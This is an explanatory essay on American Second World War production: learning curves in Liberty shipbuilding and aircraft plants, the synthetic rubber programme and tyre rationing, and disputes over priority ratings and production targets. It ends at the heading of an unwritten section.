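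Most of the workers were new to the trade. The shipbuilding workforce, which built warships as well as cargo ships, grew from 63,000 in January 1935 to 1,722,000 in December 1943 (Bureau of Labor Statistics [BLS], 1944). A growing share of the workers were women, absenteeism was fairly high, and many people left soon after they started.

Eighteen yards built about 2,710 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, in Invention & Technology, puts the number at 2,708. It also says that American shipbuilding had collapsed before the war.

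### Days and hours

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days to build. The seven ships that yards delivered in 1941 averaged 212 days, and by January 1943 the average was 50, according to *Capacity of One Liberty Ship*. The median for all of 1943 was 39. In November 1942 a Kaiser yard at Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying its keel. This was a publicity stunt that relied on unusually extensive preparation, and much of the fitting-out was done after the launch.

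Labour hours fell much less than building time. Hours per ship fell by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122 per cent. Building time fell further because the yards put more people on each ship. Maritime Reporter gives an average of 592,000 hours per ship, which is about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day for 212 days, or nearly 1,500 people for 50 days. A yard with enough workers, cranes and space could have cut its building time by three quarters without saving any labour.

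Costs fell even less, by about 15 per cent according to Maritime Reporter, from $2 million a ship to under $1.7 million. Each ship still needed an engine and some 6,850 tons of steel, however fast the crew worked.

### The learning curve

The learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number of units made grows. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a formula for it, after studying the cost of building one model of aeroplane in one plant. If L₁ is the labour that the first unit takes, and Lₙ is the labour that the nth unit takes, then

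Lₙ = L₁ × n⁻ᵇ

The exponent b measures how fast labour per ship falls as a yard builds more ships. Each doubling of the number built multiplies labour per ship by 2⁻ᵇ, whether from the first ship to the second or from the 100th to the 200th, so the saving per doubling is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. For a saving of 20 per cent, 2⁻ᵇ is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The eighth ship comes after three doublings, so it takes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51 per cent, of the labour of the first.

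| Ship number | Labour with 20% saving per doubling (first ship = 100) | Labour with 10% saving per doubling (first ship = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 |
| 8 | 51 | 73 |
| 16 | 41 | 66 |
| 32 | 33 | 59 |
| 64 | 26 | 53 |
| 128 | 21 | 48 |

Wright found a labour saving of about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and later researchers have often found the same for aircraft. The saving across the Liberty programme looks closer to 10 per cent. An average yard built about 150 ships. If labour hours per ship fell to 45 per cent of their starting level over those 150 ships, then 150⁻ᵇ = 0.45, so b is about 0.16 and the saving is about 10 per cent per doubling. With a saving of 20 per cent, the average yard would have reached 45 per cent by its twelfth ship, and its 150th would have taken only a fifth of the labour of the first.

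This is a rough fit. The December 1941 figure is an average that probably includes some second or third ships, which took fewer hours than the first, so the saving in a typical yard may have been somewhat more than 10 per cent. The yards also built very different numbers of ships. A bigger problem is that some curve of this kind will pass through any two falling numbers, so the fit can't show that practice caused the fall. Other things also changed in the yards between 1941 and 1944.

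### Cranes and cracked hulls

Earlier studies of the Liberty ships generally assumed that a yard's equipment stayed much the same once it was open. The economist Peter Thompson checked this against historical records that earlier researchers had not been able to use. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), he found that gains in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, were strongly associated with increases in capital (cranes, shops and machinery) per worker and a decline in the quality of its ships. These two changes left little of the gain to be explained by learning.

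Thompson made a more moderate claim in a 2001 journal article. According to *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), he collected better data on capital, found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and concluded that output per worker had grown mostly because the capital stock had grown.

Economists often assume that a 1 per cent rise in capital per hour of work raises output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent. On that assumption, capital per hour would have to rise to about 3.4 times its starting level to raise output per hour by half, and to about eleven times to produce the whole gain of 122 per cent. A threefold increase is believable, since some yards laid their first keels while they were still building the yard itself, but an elevenfold increase is not. Equipment may have mattered more in a shipyard than this assumes,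 but the rough calculation still supports Thompson's later position over his 1997 one.

Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Wartime ships had nearly 1,500 significant fractures, and three of the 2,710 Liberty ships broke in two. The *John P. Gaines* sank in November 1943, and ten people died. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel became brittle below a certain temperature, which ships could meet in the North Atlantic. She also showed that the cracks did not start in the welds, although people had first blamed inexperienced welders and hurried yards. A crack in a riveted hull tended to stop at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it could spread from one plate to the next. Many cracks began at the square corners of the cargo hatches, and overloading made cracks more likely. Builders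 later reinforced the hulls and changed the hatches.

If Tipper was right, a ship's chance of cracking depended heavily on its steel, route and load, so fractures are an imperfect measure of how carefully a yard had worked. Careless work could still have given cracks more places to start. Lower quality probably explains much less of the gain than capital does, since it is hard to see how a yard could save half its labour through careless work and still build ships that crossed the Atlantic. The Commission had in any case chosen a crude ship. Its builders expected it to last five years or, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a single trip, but many Liberty ships were still at sea in the 1960s.

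Researchers had also reported that the yards lost much of what they had learned, so experience from a year earlier counted for little. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson re-estimated the rate of forgetting from National Archives records, accounting for changes in the types of ship each yard built. He found a much lower rate than earlier studies had, possibly zero. That is surprising given how many workers left. One explanation is that much of the knowledge was in the yard's layout, fixtures and order of work, which stayed when workers quit.

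### Experience or the passage of time

Cause and effect are hard to separate in learning-curve studies, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus described this problem in 2014, and Lafond and colleagues use his model. Suppose that general technical progress makes a product 5 per cent cheaper every year, however many units the factory has made. Suppose also that each 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by 2 per cent, and that sales would grow by 5 per cent a year at a constant price. Output then grows by about 15 per cent a year, and the total number ever made soon grows at the same rate. Cost falls by 5 per cent for every 15 per cent growth in the total, so b appears to be one third. An analyst would report Wright's result, a saving of about 20 per cent per doubling, even though experience had saved nothing.

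Another problem is that if output rises by a similar percentage each year, cumulative output rises in step with time, so a statistician can't tell which of them lowers the cost.

Military production in the Second World War avoids much of this problem, because the services bought what they needed at the front, largely regardless of price. When the War Production Board ranked its criteria for placing contracts in March 1942, speed of delivery came first and price was not on the list. Orders also rose and fell abruptly. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle kept falling. The fall in hours therefore followed the total number made rather than the current rate of production.

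Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of American wartime data and separated the effect of experience, meaning the total number of units of a product made so far, from a time trend. They included an estimate of prewar production in that total for the two sets that record costs and prices, but not for the one that records labour hours. The time trend covers any improvement that would have happened without making more of the product, such as improvement from new ideas in other industries.

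| Data | What it records | Cost saving per doubling of experience, after allowing for time | Share of the cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit, by month | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products of all kinds | Cost per unit at two dates | 4% | 60% |
| Branches of the War Department | Contract prices, by month | 7% | 54% |

When Lafond and colleagues counted experience alone, they estimated that each doubling of cumulative output saved 20 per cent of labour hours, as Wright had found. When they also allowed for time, their preferred method reduced the estimate to 14 per cent. They concluded that experience and time had contributed about equally, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion.

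The contract-price result is the least certain. When the researchers let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared from those data, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one they first found. Their estimates also depend on how much experience they assume firms had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier production equalled a fifth of the wartime total. They tried many other assumptions and found that the share due to time could not plausibly exceed about 70 per cent.

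"Experience" in these figures includes practice and anything else that grew with the number of units, such as research or, in the labour-hours data, extra machinery. Extra machinery cuts labour hours, but the firm or the government has to pay for it, so total cost falls less. This may partly explain the smaller savings in the other two rows. The labour-hours data also come mostly from the aircraft industry, which improved unusually fast.

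### Aircraft plants short of capacity

Ethan Ilzetzki found another weakness in the older studies. The armed services tended to buy from the plants they expected to deliver, so a plant that was already productive would have built more aircraft by the end of the war and would look as though it had learned from building them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, shows this pattern in monthly reports on 83 aircraft models in 61 plants. Production lines with more experience had already been more productive in the preceding twelve months.

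To get round this, he looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to a plant's performance. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each production line's orders from the output of the same type at all other lines. When the Allies invaded Italy and moved from island to island in the Pacific, for example, demand for transport planes rose everywhere, so a transport plant received more orders whether or not it was efficient.

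On average, a production line whose orders rose by 1 per cent was making about a third of a per cent more aircraft per hour of labour within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by about as much. Ilzetzki measured capital mainly by the floor space in use, but adding each plant's spending on equipment made almost no difference. The gain therefore came on top of any extra machinery the plants had bought, which differs from Thompson's result for the shipyards.

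Ilzetzki's most distinctive finding is that when orders rose, labour productivity grew about 60 per cent more in the plants that had started the war busiest than in the others, and total factor productivity grew about twice as much. He calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant that cannot meet new orders by hiring people for spare shifts has to find a better way to work. He measured how busy each plant was by comparing the hours it worked with the hours it would have worked if its Monday-morning crew had been there day and night. By the end of 1942 the median plant was at 52 per cent of that level, against about 35 per cent in peacetime.

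The busy plants outsourced more than the others, sending about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside feeder plants in the six months after a jump in orders, much as Ford did at Willow Run in 1943. The busy plants also kept absenteeism down better. Ilzetzki found suggestive evidence, from company reports and newspapers, that they were more likely to switch from building each aircraft by hand to using production lines.

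The busy plants may also have differed from the others in ways he could not see. They were older on average, though adjusting for age slightly strengthened the result. He compared plants with one another, so his estimates leave out anything that raised productivity across the whole industry. If plants copied each other's methods, the full effect of the orders was larger than he measured.

### Where the studies agree

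Thompson, Lafond and colleagues, and Ilzetzki all reject the explanation of the curve that workers simply got faster through practice. Between them, they found that new equipment, general technical progress and the choice of which plants got the orders can each produce the same downward slope. Lafond and colleagues leave open how experience lowers costs, but Ilzetzki found that managers in his aircraft plants achieved the gains by changing production methods, outsourcing work and fighting absenteeism, and that they did so because they had large orders.

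The dispute over capital matters less for whether large orders reduced the labour needed to build each weapon, because the Liberty yards had their cranes only because the government wanted thousands of ships. It does matter for total cost, since cranes had to be paid for, while workers gained practice at no extra cost as they built ships. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall in hours to learning will overestimate the fall in cost.

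Studies disagree about whether accumulated experience or the current rate of production matters more. Once Lafond and colleagues had allowed for experience and time, the current rate made almost no difference. Ilzetzki found nearly the reverse: when he allowed for current production, the effect of experience faded quickly, although he cautions that the two are very hard to separate in his data. Individual cases also differ. The hours needed to build each Ford armoured car kept falling after output dropped, but a 1999 study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that productivity stopped rising when the plant cut production. If the current rate matters more, a country would lose much of the gain soon after it reduced its orders.

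An early study of wartime shipyards, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that rates of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. The cost of a Liberty ship ranged from $1,543,000 to $2,099,000 depending on the builder. A planner therefore could not have relied on one yard's learning curve to predict progress at another.

The savings also did not transfer easily to a new product. When yards changed from Liberty ships to the faster Victory ships, some had to lay off workers or have them rebuild the slipways, and they lost part of the savings from repeating one design. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that most wartime learning was specific to the product, and that little of it lasted because the country soon stopped making those products.

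## Synthetic rubber: an industry built from almost nothing

The United States had very little latent capacity in rubber, whereas shipbuilders in 1941 had at least a few yards, a simple design and engine makers with time to spare. The country grew almost no rubber, and its chemical firms had made synthetic rubber only in small amounts. Building a replacement industry took more than two years after Pearl Harbor. In the meantime, Americans relied on the stockpile and drove less.

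### The loss of natural rubber

About 97 per cent of American rubber came from South-East Asia, according to Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*. Most of it went into tyres. Consumption rose from 591,000 long tons in 1939 to 781,000 in 1941, or about 65,000 a month. (A long ton is 2,240 pounds, and the rubber trade counted in long tons.)

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and controlled nearly all the rubber plantations by April. The Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* records that 114,000 tons of rubber left the Far East for the United States between Pearl Harbor and early February. With these last cargoes, the stockpile peaked at 634,000 tons in April, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

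Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compared the country's rubber supply with demand for the eighteen months from July 1942. The country had 578,000 tons in stock and expected to import 53,000. The armed forces, the allies and essential civilian users would need 842,000 tons, or about 47,000 a month, with nothing for private cars. At that rate the rubber would run out in August 1943.

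Other sources could not fill the gap. Latin America supplied 26,000 tons in 1943, though officials had hoped for 60,000. Factories could reclaim about 350,000 tons a year from old rubber, but a tyre made entirely of reclaimed rubber lasted less than half as long as a new one. The public collected some 400,000 tons of scrap rubber in the summer of 1942. But most reclaimed rubber came from an established trade, and Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, concludes that the collection drives mainly helped morale.

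### A known process and a German partner

Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule, isoprene. Chemists can make a similar material by linking other small molecules. The German chemical cartel IG Farben had developed Buna S, which combines about three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene. Making it takes three kinds of plant, one for each ingredient and one to join them. American firms already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so nobody had a supply to divert. In 1942 the United States made 3,721 tons of Buna S, less than two days' rubber consumption at the 1941 rate.

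Standard Oil of New Jersey had a share in the German process through patent agreements with IG Farben dating from the late 1920s. When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, the two companies divided their joint patents. Standard took the rights for the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben took the rest of the world. But Standard could not learn how to run a plant from the patents, and in 1940 IG Farben refused to describe its equipment for joining the ingredients.

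In March 1942 Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, blamed the shortage on this partnership. Standard denied it. In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) agrees that the exchange was lopsided, because Standard was dealing as a business with a company that had become an agent of the Nazi government. But Standard had been the first to raise the subject of synthetic rubber with American military planners, in January 1939. Solo puts more blame on the government, which employed nobody able to judge such an agreement.

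### Hesitation in 1940 and 1941

Standard first proposed a jointly owned company with the tyre makers, but dropped the idea in 1940 for fear of an antitrust suit. That July, a committee under the National Defense Advisory Commission recommended plants to make 100,000 tons a year. It got that figure by asking companies how much they would like to build.

The money had to come from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, controlled by Jesse Jones, a Houston businessman who took pride in lending public money without losing it. In November Jones cut the plan to about 40,000 tons. In February 1941 he shelved it, after his deputy calculated that the country had enough rubber for three years. He then offered four demonstration plants of 2,500 tons each, with no butadiene plant to supply them. Knudsen had the 40,000-ton programme revived in May, but nobody had begun building a butadiene plant by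 the day of Pearl Harbor.

Jones also limited the stockpile by refusing to pay more than 18.5 cents a pound. He argued that higher bids would only persuade growers to hold out for a better price. Field is unpersuaded, because the growers had a lot of spare capacity and Jones could have threatened to build synthetic plants if they refused to sell.

Solo is more forgiving about the size of the synthetic programme, since nobody in 1940 could prove that 100,000 tons was better than 40,000. Roosevelt shared Jones's doubts, and a subsidised industry might have made rubber more expensive for consumers after the war. But these arguments do not excuse the neglect of butadiene. Making it was the step American firms had the least experience with, and even a small plant would have exposed some of the faults that engineers had to correct in 1943 and 1944.

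### Oil or grain

After Pearl Harbor the government raised its target for synthetic rubber to 400,000 tons a year in January, 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April. Under the March plan, almost all of the butadiene would come from petroleum. Standard's method made butadiene from butylene, a refinery by-product that oil companies also needed for high-octane aviation fuel.

Chemical firms could also make butadiene from alcohol, which the United States had unused capacity to produce. The country had a surplus of more than a billion bushels of wheat. Whisky distillers had idle stills because they were making far less spirit in 1940 than in 1936, and in January 1942 the War Production Board ordered them to turn 60 per cent of their capacity over to industrial alcohol. Senators from farm states held hearings that spring to ask why the rubber programme was ignoring grain. In May the board raised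 the alcohol-based part of the programme from 40,000 tons to 220,000. Jones later testified that he had thought alcohol could only be used for drinking.

In July Congress passed a bill to make rubber from farm and forest products. Roosevelt vetoed it on 6 August and appointed a committee to settle the matter. The senators behind the bill had wanted a market for their voters' grain, but they were right that making rubber from alcohol would be faster. Alcohol supplied about 82 per cent of the country's butadiene in 1943 and 65 per cent in 1944.

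### The Baruch committee

Roosevelt's committee consisted of Bernard Baruch, a financier who had run industrial mobilisation in the First World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had a staff of about 25 and reported within five weeks.

Conant and colleagues found a programme costing more than $600 million that relied on one part-time technical adviser and committees drawn from industry. Several agencies had overlapping authority over it. Officials had not taken up a Soviet offer in February 1942 to share ten years' experience of making synthetic rubber. For six weeks the Rubber Reserve Company, a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, had kept smaller tyre firms from learning how to mix the new rubber with other ingredients.

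The committee advised against replacing any process already in the plan, even with a better one, because a change would cause delays in 1943. Instead, it raised the planned output of Buna S from 705,000 to 845,000 tons a year. It also asked for a single administrator with authority over all rubber matters. Within a week, Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad. Jeffers spent much of his time fighting the armed services for materials. Early in 1943, Time reported that James Byrnes, who settled such disputes for the White House, had let him go ahead with plants for 452,000 tons, less than half of what the committee had wanted.

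By then the firms had pooled their patents and technical information. They paid no royalties on Buna S, because Standard contributed its patents and the government seized IG Farben's. The tyre companies gave up their own versions and made the same rubber, which the government called GR-S. To save scarce materials, Rubber Reserve also drew up a standard design for the plants that joined the two ingredients. The committee was uneasy because nobody had ever run such a plant, and asked for one to be finished quickly as a test.

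The government eventually paid about $700 million for 51 plants. It owned them, as it did many other war plants, and paid companies a fee to run them. Solo points out that an operator earned the same fee whether or not it improved the process. This probably mattered little in 1943, when the task was to get the plants running, but it gave companies little reason to develop better rubber later.

### Petrol rationing to save tyres

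The country's largest store of rubber was the tyres on its vehicles, which held about a million tons. Drivers were wearing down car tyres eight times faster than they were being replaced, and the committee expected most of the 27 million passenger cars to be off the road in 1943 if this continued. Without cars, workers in many places could not have reached the war plants.

The committee therefore recommended nationwide petrol rationing, which it called "wholly a measure of rubber saving". Parts of the country already had rationing, but the nation as a whole had plenty of oil. Average driving had fallen from about 9,000 miles a year before the war to 6,700, and the committee wanted to cut it to 5,000. A speed limit of 35 miles an hour would make tyres last nearly 40 per cent longer. In return, drivers would get enough retreads and replacement tyres to keep necessary cars running.

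Jeffers imposed the speed limit in September. Printing and transport problems delayed nationwide rationing until 1 December, as Roosevelt (1942) explained in his *Letter to the Rubber Director and the Price Administrator*. Rationing would save tyres only if drivers believed that rubber would be scarce. According to a wartime press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, officials' contradictory statements had not encouraged that belief.

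American consumption of new rubber, natural and synthetic together, fell from 781,000 tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942. That saving was more than twice the entire output of GR-S in 1943. Most of it came before nationwide petrol rationing, when the government almost completely stopped the sale of tyres for private cars. Those tyres normally used 250,000 tons of rubber a year. Rationing made the ban bearable by making old tyres last longer.

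### Output and what set the pace

The GR-S figures below come from pslc.ws, a teaching site on polymers, and the consumption figures from Field.

| Year | GR-S output (long tons) | All new rubber used (long tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 711,000 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | no figure |

The committee had expected 400,000 tons in 1943 if the plants opened on schedule, but the country got less than half that. Measured in tons, supply met need in the first half of 1944, when unused stocks of synthetic rubber rose from 44,000 to 104,000 tons because the tyre factories could not process it fast enough.

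The shortage of natural rubber lasted longer. Manufacturers had to blend some into almost everything they made, and heavy truck and aircraft tyres had to use only natural rubber. Government experts had told the committee that natural rubber would be at most 10 per cent of the total, but its share was about 30 per cent at the end of the war. Stocks fell to 94,000 tons by the end of 1944. In 1945 the War Production Board forecast that stocks would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan.

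Money did not hold the programme back after Pearl Harbor. Butadiene did, because its plants needed boilers, pumps, valves and heat exchangers that shipyards and aviation-fuel refineries also wanted. Field lists when the main plants opened and what they had made by June 1944:

| Source of butadiene | Plants opened | Rated capacity (tons a year) | Output to June 1944 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | February, July and August 1943 | 220,000 | 321,370 |
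| Petroleum | April and May 1943; February and April 1944 | 195,000 | 64,570 |

The alcohol plants were simpler than the petroleum plants and used less of the scarce equipment, and in 1944 they ran at nearly twice their rated capacity. Refiners diverted some of the petroleum plants' butylene to aviation fuel. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, nearly 7,000 men worked twelve-hour days, seven days a week, at one alcohol-based site in Institute, West Virginia, and the rubber units there began operating seven months after construction started.

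Conversion was less successful than hoped in synthetic rubber. Oil-industry officials had suggested in February 1942 that refineries with idle equipment could make butadiene quickly, but work did not start until almost a year later, when refineries were busy again. The second-hand equipment broke down so often that the rubber director's office later called much of its use "false economy".

In spring 1941 the companies warned that substantial production would take 24 to 30 months. Their estimate was right, counting from the first large target in January 1942. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* credited the programme with completing ten years of development in two, and American Affairs ranks it among the most successful industrial policies in American history. Solo calls it a failure by its own targets, which the country survived because the great test of 1943 never came. The engineers worked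 quickly, but the government asked them to start too late to be ready for 1943.

### What an earlier start would have cost

Field estimates what it would have cost to stockpile enough natural rubber to replace the entire wartime output of synthetic, about 1.34 million tons:

- **Stockpile:** $600 million for the rubber at 20 cents a pound, plus $180 million for storage, or $780 million.
- **Synthetic programme:** $700 million for the plants, plus two years' running costs at $2 million a day, or about $2.16 billion.

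The stockpile looks much cheaper, but it would have been hard to build in time. In 1941, a record year, imports exceeded consumption by about 240,000 tons. At that rate the extra rubber would have taken more than five years to collect, and natural rubber keeps for only three to five years. Growers could have produced more, so a larger reserve was certainly possible, but probably not one large enough to make synthetic rubber unnecessary.

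A small synthetic rubber industry would have been cheap insurance. In September 1940 the military's planners recommended $50 million for the plants, about 7 per cent of what the government later spent. Even if the 100,000-ton programme had taken 30 months from November 1940, it would have reached full production by May 1943, and its engineers would have run into the problems with butadiene before the country depended on synthetic rubber.

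Field also argues that the shortage made an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible. Americans used 222,000 tons more rubber in 1944 than in 1943, and he treats the increase as roughly what the invasion required. Even after using up the natural stockpile, the country would have been 83,000 tons short. The 222,000-ton figure probably overstates the invasion's needs, because the committee had planned to put about 185,000 tons of Buna S into tyres for private cars in 1944. A shortage of landing craft was another obstacle.

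The one other source of rubber was guayule, a desert shrub that needed the earliest start of all because it takes four years to mature. In 1930 the Army sent Major Dwight Eisenhower to study it. He recommended subsidising 400,000 acres, enough for about 71,000 tons of rubber a year, and nothing came of his report. Congress voted money for guayule in March 1942, but growers ploughed most of the plants under before they had yielded much rubber.

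## Dividing steel, copper and aluminium among the programmes

Nearly everything the armed services had on order in 1942 contained steel, copper or both, as did the boilers, pumps and valves that the rubber plants had to compete for. The orders had grown beyond what the country could make. According to the *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946), by March 1942 Congress had voted or was about to vote nearly $165 billion for the war, about one and a half times the national income expected that year. The services had yet to commit about $90 billion of it, and their buyers were under great pressure to do so quickly.

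An economy that takes on too many orders can finish fewer goods than if it had started only what it could complete. Suppose a country has the materials and workers for 100 tanks and starts 150. Its hull makers may finish 130, while the engine makers, short of copper and machinists, finish 70. The army then has 70 tanks, and the steel in the other 60 hulls would have been more useful in a ship. In March the Planning Committee warned Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, that excess orders would lead to half-made goods that nobody could complete, new factories without materials and old ones standing idle.

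### Priority ratings

The government at first chose among orders by assigning priority ratings, which determined the orders suppliers had to fill first. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), the scale originally used the letters A, B and C, each divided into ten grades. A mill had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order.

The ratings soon lost their meaning. Officers risked blame if a contract they had rated low ran late, but not for giving high ratings. Contractors could also rate their own orders to subcontractors, and they tended to mark everything A-1. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added higher ratings, up to AAA.

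Suppose a mill can roll 100,000 tons of steel plate a month. In March it holds A-1 orders for 60,000 tons for tanks, 50,000 for freighters and 40,000 for destroyers, and an A-2 order for 20,000 tons for railway wagons. The manager must fill the A-1 orders first, so the wagon maker gets nothing. But the ratings don't determine how he should divide 100,000 tons among 150,000 tons of A-1 orders. He fills the orders for tanks and destroyers, perhaps because they arrived first.

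The freighter yard complains to Washington and gets a new rating above A-1. In April the mill fills the yard's 50,000-ton order first, and the tank and destroyer builders compete for the rest. They complain too, and by June all three have the new rating. The mill again has 150,000 tons of top-rated orders and still rolls only 100,000 tons. It may even have more orders than before, because customers who expect to get two thirds of what they ask for have a reason to order 50 percent more than they need.

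The copper mills face the same problem and may solve it differently. If the steel mill favours tanks and the copper mill favours freighters, neither customer can finish its product. Ratings rank orders but don't reduce the number of tanks to be built.

Similar problems arose across the economy. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) describes locomotive plants that switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. Manufacturers also hoarded materials. In a 1942 study, the Planning Committee found that inventories had grown faster since 1939 than sales could justify, and attributed this partly to the priority ratings.

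The services also had little idea how much metal they needed. According to Gropman, their joint Munitions Board had estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war. The real requirement was close to a million tons.

Civilian production was easier to cut. In October 1941 officials stopped inessential building and banned copper from almost all civilian products. In 1942 Nelson ended the manufacture of more than 400 civilian goods that used iron and steel. These bans released metal, but officials still had to decide how to divide it among military programmes such as tanks and destroyers.

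### The feasibility dispute

The Planning Committee had three members and a small staff. Its chairman was Robert Nathan, the economist who had written in 1940 about idle plant and idle workers. His head of research was Simon Kuznets, who had led the work on the first official estimates of American national income. They worked with Stacy May, who ran the War Production Board's statistics.

National income is the total that people and firms earn from production in a year, so it also measures roughly what they produce. The economists estimated how much the country could produce in the coming year, allowed for what civilians had to have, and treated the rest as the most that the war could take. Then they checked the result against supplies of metals, factories and labour. Their figures from early 1942, in billions of dollars, were:

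| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | 105 to 110 | 125 |
| Official targets for munitions and war construction | 62.6 | 110.1 |
| What the economists thought feasible | 40 | 60 |
| Military pay and food, on top of either figure | 7 | 10 |

With pay and food included, the official targets would have taken about 65 per cent of national income in 1942 and 96 per cent in 1943. That would have left $5 billion for civilians in 1943, or less than $40 a head. The calculation is rough, since a country can run down its equipment for a while, but that would not have closed the gap. The economists' figures implied shares of about 44 and 56 per cent, close to Mark Harrison's later estimates of what the United States actually spent, 40 and 53 per cent.

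On 17 March Nathan and May sent Nelson these totals and a list of possible cuts for 1942. The list did not cut aircraft or merchant ships, but it reduced Army weapons and ammunition from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion and halved military and housing construction. They told Nelson that they did not defend the individual cuts and only wanted to give people something to argue over.

Five months later the targets were still far too high. Kuznets wrote a fuller analysis in August, in which he also complained that nobody was responsible for the total. Each procurement agency set its own goals without considering what the others were asking for. He wanted military and civilian officials to decide together what was feasible, and the committee proposed a high-ranking body to make that decision.

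Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran supply for the Army, replied in September in a memorandum quoted in the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's book *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. He agreed that production needed better scheduling, but called the data unreliable and said that Kuznets's estimates did not differ enough to justify "a wholesale change in goals". He would rather trust the president, Nelson and officers who knew something about production than a board of "economists and statisticians". He recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men".

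Somervell reasonably objected that the data were new and uncertain, and he was right that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme. But he acknowledged that production would probably run three months behind the 1942 targets, and the committee took this as an admission that the targets were too high.

The War Production Board took up the question on 6 October. By then the military wanted $92 billion of munitions and construction in 1943. Work left over from 1942 brought the total to $97 billion, while Kuznets estimated that $75 billion was feasible. About $49 billion of the total was for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, which Roosevelt was unlikely to cut. If those were not cut, everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. May pointed out that metals were short too, with copper 26 per cent below requirements and aluminium 14 per cent below.

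Kuznets also suggested that the military keep its targets but schedule production to reach them three months late. He thought this would work as well as a formal cut and meet less opposition.

On 13 October the board resolved that the programme was impossible, and six days later Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, which parts could wait until 1944. In late November they cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion. HistoryNet describes the settlement as a compromise in which the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed maximum production, and Nelson accepted a system for dividing metals that soldiers and civilians would run together.

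The economists were right about the total but less accurate about its parts. The War Production Board later valued 1943 output of munitions, war construction and new plant at $79.8 billion, a little above Kuznets's $75 billion and far below $97 billion. In March 1942 the committee thought industry could build at least 105,000 aircraft in 1943. The board's Aircraft Branch preferred a goal of 88,000, and factories built about 85,000. The committee was too pessimistic about ships. It expected the yards to fall about a million tons short of Roosevelt's 1942 goal of eight million tons, but they met it.

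### The invasion of France

In early 1942 General Marshall hoped to invade France in 1943. Lacey argues that the feasibility dispute helped delay the invasion. The economists had shown that American factories could not equip the necessary forces in time, and Marshall very reluctantly changed his mind. The Hoover Institution's reviewer accepts this account.

In July 1942 the Allies decided to land in North Africa that autumn, and American planners recognised then that this would probably rule out invading France in 1943. The board did not vote on the production targets until October, so the timing suggests that its vote did not cause the delay.

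Ships were another limit. In the First World War each American soldier sent overseas needed 7.9 tons of cargo space, and Somervell assumed at least ten tons in the Second. At that rate, all the merchant ships Roosevelt wanted for 1942 could have supported about 800,000 men. In May the Planning Committee observed that submarines were sinking ships faster than the yards were building them. Alexander Field blames the shortage of rubber. The Allies were also short of landing craft.

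The dispute probably gave Marshall one more reason to accept a date he would have had to accept anyway. It may have had more influence on the size of the forces. The military had asked for 14 million people, and the committee wanted a smaller ground army because it doubted that ships could carry and supply so many troops. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes a key decision about the size of the forces that followed the dispute. The forces peaked at about 12 million. Gropman notes that Nelson had doubted whether the country could supply even 10.8 million, so the civilians could be too cautious as well.

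### The Controlled Materials Plan

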